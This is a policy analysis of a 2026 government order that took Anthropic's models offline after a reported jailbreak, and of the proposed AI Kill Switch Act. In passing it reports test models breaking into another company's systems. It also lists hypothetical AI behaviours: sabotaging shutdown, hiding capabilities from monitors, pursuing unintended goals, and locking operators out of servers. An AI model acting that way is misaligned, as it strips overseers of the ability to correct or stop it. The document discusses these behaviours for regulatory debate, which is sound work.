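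Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this particular jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It does less to answer Sacks's larger worry, since one gap in the guardrails might lead to others, and Anthropic accepted that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a report on the flaw and thought the reaction was significantly overblown, although she read it at Anthropic's request. The government did not make its technical case in the letter, and what it gave Anthropic at first was verbal. It is therefore hard to tell how serious a flaw officials had reason to believe they were dealing with on June 12. That matters more to the charge of abuse than how serious the flaw turned out to be.

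### Whether using a model is exporting it

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a license to export something. The department had used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. Applying one to a chatbot required several further steps, and the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions most of them.

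The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including Russia and China, but it did not identify any such use, and the order covered foreigners from all countries. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The bigger difficulty is whether using Fable counts as an "export". Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable sends questions and gets answers, and never receives its weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls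 to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

Commerce could reply that access to a model might in time give away much of what its weights contain, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build, for example, tools for cyberattacks. This might justify blocking those answers, but it is harder to see how it justifies blocking the whole model unless the filters don't work. Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal framework plausible on its face, so calling the order plainly lawless would be too strong.

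On June 23 Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer that had lost a tool it was paying for, sued. Among other things, it argued that the models and their outputs are "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some sanctions. This argument resembles the censorship argument. But the protection comes from a different statute than the one Commerce relied on, and the department lifted its controls a week after the suit.

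Members of Congress also tried to find out what the rule was. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what evidence supported the order, whether other companies' models had the same capability, and who could decide to restore access. One of the four was Obernolte, the sponsor of the preemption bill, who could consistently oppose interference with developers by both the states and a federal department.

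### How the models came back

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that Lutnick cited "significant progress" in daily talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

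Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. It described these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work. But it made them while its best products were off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is doubtful that they were fully voluntary.

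### Ball, Sacks and the advocates of open AI

On the first night, Ball couldn't decide whether the order was "lawfare" aimed at Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery", but wrote that either way it was "simply cartoonish". He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar the British from using American models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

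Four days later, in *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) developed the point with an analogy to a country that has a large drug industry and no drug regulator. The government offers voluntary safety reviews, one company skips them because they are voluntary, a few patients are hospitalized, and the government bans the company's drug indefinitely. Within weeks, regulation goes from implausibly lax to "incomprehensibly strict". Ball also criticized Anthropic, whose stand-ins in the story are obstinate and too literal-minded. But he objected mainly that the government had published no text, so there was "no actual policy to criticize".

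Ball's 2025 draft outlined an alternative. If it had been law, Anthropic would have had to publish in advance the conditions under which it would stop deploying a model, and explain when and how it used independent evaluators to check its safeguards. Officials and outsiders could then have compared the Amazon report with a written standard. But the draft gave nobody the power to settle a dispute over whether a model met that standard, which was the dispute between Anthropic and the administration in June. Ball has since become Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, according to *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*, though the order he criticized in June hurt OpenAI's main rival.

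Sacks's defense is in tension with his earlier support for preemption, although a person can consistently want one national authority over AI and want it to act firmly on security. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for promoting fear of AI, but in June he cited the company's warnings as a reason to take the danger seriously. He had a point about Anthropic's own position, since Amodei had argued days before the letter that government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks. But Amodei's conditions included third-party assessment and protection against political favoritism, and the June order did not publicly meet either.

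Advocates of open AI treated the shutdown as proof of their case. In *The Anthropic Fable Farce*, the researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) called it close to a controlled demonstration that governments can't lock down advanced AI, and argued that only open, decentralized systems offer lasting safety. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus recalled the 1990s, when the government classified encryption as a munition and activists got around the rule by printing the source code as a book (*Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos*, 2026). But encryption controls failed because the code was already circulating, whereas Fable's weights stayed with Anthropic and the model went offline within hours. The episode shows that a government can stop a closed model quite easily, which is a reason to favor open weights only for people who fear the government more than the model.

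Marc Andreessen's view is less clear. His firm had campaigned against a far milder shutdown clause in California, but according to Coinlive, a long post he wrote on AI regulation parodies both its opponents and its supporters.

### Was it retaliation?

There are good reasons for suspicion. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter as vindication. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it, and it included no standard that Anthropic could meet to restore access to its models.

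Other facts suggest that officials acted out of alarm rather than revenge. The complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing power, so it had little to gain from a shutdown. Sacks said the administration first asked for a fix. Anthropic's published concessions are about security testing and do not mention the weapons and surveillance terms that started the feud. On the day Commerce partly relented, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. This makes it less likely that officials were singling out a company they disliked, and it also suggests that the licensing system Ball had feared was spreading without a statute.

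The speed of the reversal is ambiguous evidence of motive. Officials who wanted to destroy Anthropic would probably not have settled in 18 days. But an official who only wanted to show the company who was in charge could also have stopped then, having obtained a more cooperative partner. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the risk of another shutdown still threatened the company's plans to go public. The charge of retaliation is plausible but unproven. The abuse argument's narrower claim, that a single office could order a shutdown alone, does not depend on motive. One cabinet secretary's letter took a product with hundreds of millions of users off the market before any court or outside body had examined the reasons.

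## July to December 2026: the AI Kill Switch Act and its critics

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. In June the government had had to use an export rule to take Anthropic's models offline. The bill would give the government a specific power to order AI models offline, and would require the largest AI companies to be able to comply.

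### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to "covered technology", meaning AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. A company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

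The definition covers operators, although the sponsors describe this as a rule for developers. A software company that rents another firm's model and builds it into a best-selling product might qualify, even though it has no access to the servers the model runs on.

The thresholds could also change, because the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the technology's importance to national security, and anything else the Secretary finds relevant. Under SB 1047, only California's legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum. H.R. 9917 has no fixed minimum, so Ball's warning that regulators tend to widen their remit applies more strongly to it.

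A covered company would need the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. It would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. CISA's binding rule on these abilities is due 90 days after enactment, but the agency has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies might therefore have to comply with the rule before CISA publishes the standards.

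### When an official could order a shutdown

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement or a judge's. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
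- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have not settled who would use a kill switch, or when. This is only partly true of H.R. 9917. The bill is quite clear about who would use it but much weaker on when, because a loss-of-control scenario does not have to cause any harm, and AI models often do things their developers didn't intend. The bill's examples include a system that disobeys instructions in "another high-stakes context", a phrase it does not define.

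This matters for the abuse argument because an official who wanted to punish a company would have to invent ten deaths, but could probably find a real case of a model pursuing an unintended goal. If a chatbot gave slanted answers about an election, against its developer's instructions, the official might call the election a high-stakes context. A court could well disagree, but the model would already be offline by then.

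Any order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could be as narrow as telling a company to suspend an account that the Secretary had identified as at risk of causing another incident, breaking the law, or violating the company's own terms of service. Terms of service often restrict what people may write with a model, so anyone who accepts the censorship argument has at least as much reason to worry about this clause as about a full shutdown. Suspending one user's account might also attract no attention, unlike taking a popular model offline.

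The bill sets no time limit on an order and no test that a company could pass to have it lifted. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and failing to decide would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but the court would have no deadline. Appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's decision while they review it, though the bill does not mention this.

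If these rules had applied in June, Anthropic could have had a formal answer within about a week from the official who issued the order. The Secretary would also have had to report the finding and the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require it to be public. Ball complained in June that there was no policy to criticize. This bill would supply one, but the reasons for a particular order could remain secret.

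### What defiance would cost

A company could owe up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Defying an order for 18 days, the length of the June shutdown, could cost a company $360 million.

Politico reported that the bill would apply to AI companies generating at least $500 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). The bill's text is narrower because it counts only revenue from covered technology. For a company just above that line, $360 million would be 72 percent of a year's revenue from its covered models. The company would earn about $1.4 million a day from those models, and each day of defiance could cost it more than 14 times that amount. After 25 days, the fines would equal a year's revenue from the models.

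These fines are maximums. Before imposing one, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and consider whether it had acted in good faith. Even so, few companies would risk a fine. Most would obey the order and dispute it later, as Anthropic did in June, and the bill offers them no compensation if they then win in court.

### Open-weight models

The bill mentions published weights only once, in a provision that directs the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how a model's weights are made available. A company that only publishes weights for download is probably not covered, since it neither hosts the model for others nor earns $500 million from it.

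The bill could cover a company that publishes a model if the company also sells access to it. The company would then need the ability to "shut down such technology", and unlike the final version of SB 1047, the bill does not limit this duty to copies the company controls. The bill elsewhere refers to technology "of such covered entity", so the sensible reading is that the duty covers only the company's own service. Still, the ambiguity would be easy to fix before a vote. A similar one in California had threatened to make open release unlawful, and the legislature took six months to remove it.

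On either reading, an order to the developer would not stop copies that others had already downloaded. This may not trouble Lieu much for now. He told CNBC in August that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

### Whether the switch would work

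Ball, Andreessen Horowitz and Verdon do not appear to have commented publicly on the bill. Andreessen Horowitz's apparent silence is a little surprising, because the firm fought hard against a weaker shutdown clause in California. Libertarian writers and security specialists have made most of the arguments against the bill.

Ibrahim argued in Reason that the bill would slow innovation without stopping rogue AI. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen in the Washington Examiner, gives an example of a rogue AI that the switch wouldn't stop. In their scenario, an AI has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the power grid, and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. A shutdown command sent through those servers would fail.

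Geoffrey Hinton has similar doubts, though he fears AI far more than Reason's writers do. The Nobel laureate, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, said in September that a kill switch would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

The bill partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. If a model could lock out a company's staff, the company would arguably be breaking the law already, and it might fix the weakness before an emergency. But if the switch did fail, the Secretary could do little except order the company to use it, even though a system resisting shutdown is the first incident on the bill's list. The order might still help if other copies of the model were behaving normally, but the bill does not let the Secretary order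 a utility to cut off a data center's electricity. A Brown University report found that the government lacks fast legal authority to cut the power.

Another objection is that the bill might not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. The bill doesn't count anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as a covered incident, and OpenAI's models were being tested. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

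Neither point is conclusive. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken into another company is no longer in one. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would exploit that gap. The definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing, so a company that qualified because of one product might also need a switch for its unreleased models. Congress could settle both questions by stating that the exemption ends when a system leaves its test environment.

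### Security and competition

Bambauer and Nguyen also argue that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They would rather see rules on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. An op-ed on the security news site CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, develops the security argument in more detail:

1. A kill switch is a deliberate way to make a system stop working.
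2. Attackers would want to take control of it, and defenders could not keep them out forever.
3. Banks, power grids and water systems increasingly depend on AI agents.
4. A law requiring kill switches therefore adds a point of failure to the infrastructure it is meant to protect.

The op-ed compares the kill switch to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while leaving the government a way to read them. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The op-ed concedes that the comparison has limits, since the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch affects whether a system is available.

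A bigger difference is that H.R. 9917 would not give the government a key, because the company would carry out an order with its own controls. The same difference weakened a16z's comparison of SB 1047 to an encryption backdoor. As with SB 1047, the remaining risk is that companies would concentrate those controls in one place. H.R. 9917 directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems when writing the rules, but does not require backups.

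The argument is stronger against switches in chips. In a statement published by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose such switches, since foreign customers may not want chips that Washington could turn off. Reber may still be right about security, but H.R. 9917 does not put a switch in any chip. The CyberScoop op-ed makes the security complaint about a separate proposal, the Chip Security Act.

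The argument about competition also concerns foreign customers. The op-ed asks what foreign government would want to run American AI agents that a company must be able to disable remotely, and notes that Europe is already trying to depend less on American technology. The June order gave foreign customers good reason to worry even without such a law. H.R. 9917 might worry them more by making an improvised power permanent, or might reassure them a little if they thought officials would use it only for the incidents the bill lists.

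Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says it would help American companies because developers who can stop their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. This is plausible for a bank choosing between two AI agents. But if customers value a reliable off switch that much, companies already have a reason to build one, so this is a better argument for having switches than for requiring them. The case for a requirement depends more on the harm a runaway system might do to people who are not customers.

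### The case for a statute

The sponsors argue that the government already shuts down AI models and does it badly. In an August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) wrote that in June Washington had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he added. He compared the bill's powers to those federal agencies use to remove contaminated food and dangerous toys from the market.

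This is the best argument for the bill from a libertarian point of view, because it treats the statute as a limit on officials. Rozenshtein had identified the same problem in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes his argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Londoño of the Cato Institute wanted Congress to define and limit that power.

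H.R. 9917 defines a new shutdown power without limiting the government's existing power under export controls. An official who found the bill's list of incidents too restrictive could still have the Commerce Department send another letter like the one Anthropic received. Anthropic's lawyers could argue that Congress set out a shutdown procedure because it wanted officials to follow it, but the bill does not say that they must use it. Adding a sentence that made this procedure the only way to order a shutdown would restrain officials more than anything now in the bill.

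The June case shows how wide this gap is. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as addressing both the OpenAI incident and the shutdown of Anthropic's models. But a person tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards does not clearly fit any of the bill's four incidents, which all concern what the system itself does. The bill also requires an incident to have already occurred, while officials in June were worried about what hackers might do next. So the Secretary would probably have had no authority to act under the bill, and the administration would have needed the export rule again.

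Lieu also describes the response as "graduated by design: restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The text directs the Secretary to *consider* a graduated system when writing the rules and requires an order to be proportionate, but it does not require officials to try milder measures first.

Supporters have a stronger case when they defend the requirement on companies. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Lieu cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to have this capability. The poll is evidence that voters support the switch, but weaker evidence that they want Homeland Security to control it. Congress could pass the requirement without giving the department the power to issue orders, and most of the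 argument about abuse would then no longer apply.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has his own kill switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. On September 16 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican with libertarian views, blocked it. Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

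Paul also asked whether every search engine or drug-prescription tool would need a shutdown switch. He was talking about Kennedy's bill, but the question applies to the House bill too. Most such tools earn far too little to be covered, but a large search engine built on a covered model might be.

The News International reported that senators were also negotiating a "duty of care" bill that would let federal authorities seek injunctions against dangerous models. An official would have to persuade a judge before shutting a model down. This process would be slower in an emergency, but it would answer much of the argument about abuse, which is mostly about one office acting alone.

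Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes much further than H.R. 9917. It would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause the development of advanced AI. The R Street Institute attacked it as "AI authoritarianism". The blogger Scott Alexander replied that registering and inspecting chips resembles ordinary regulation.

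Alexander has a point about enforcement, since governments register and inspect aircraft without anyone calling it authoritarian. The comparison fits the ban itself less well, because ordinary regulation usually sets conditions on an activity and rarely stops a whole field from advancing. R Street's charge also has little bearing on H.R. 9917, which would not stop anyone from building a more powerful model.

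### Where the bill stands

At the start of December, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. By October 5 it had at least eleven cosponsors, most of them Democrats, and the House had held no roll-call votes on it, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress begins in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it.

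He would do so from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the chamber, on November 18. Democrats will control the House from January. Republicans have shown less interest. Kennedy told Fox News that his caucus had "no appetite" to act on AI, and Paul's objection showed how easily one senator can block a shortcut. Cato has asked Congress to define and limit the government's power over AI companies. That request will now go to a Democratic majority in the House, and one of the party's leaders there has written a bill that would add a shutdown power and leave the export rule unchanged.
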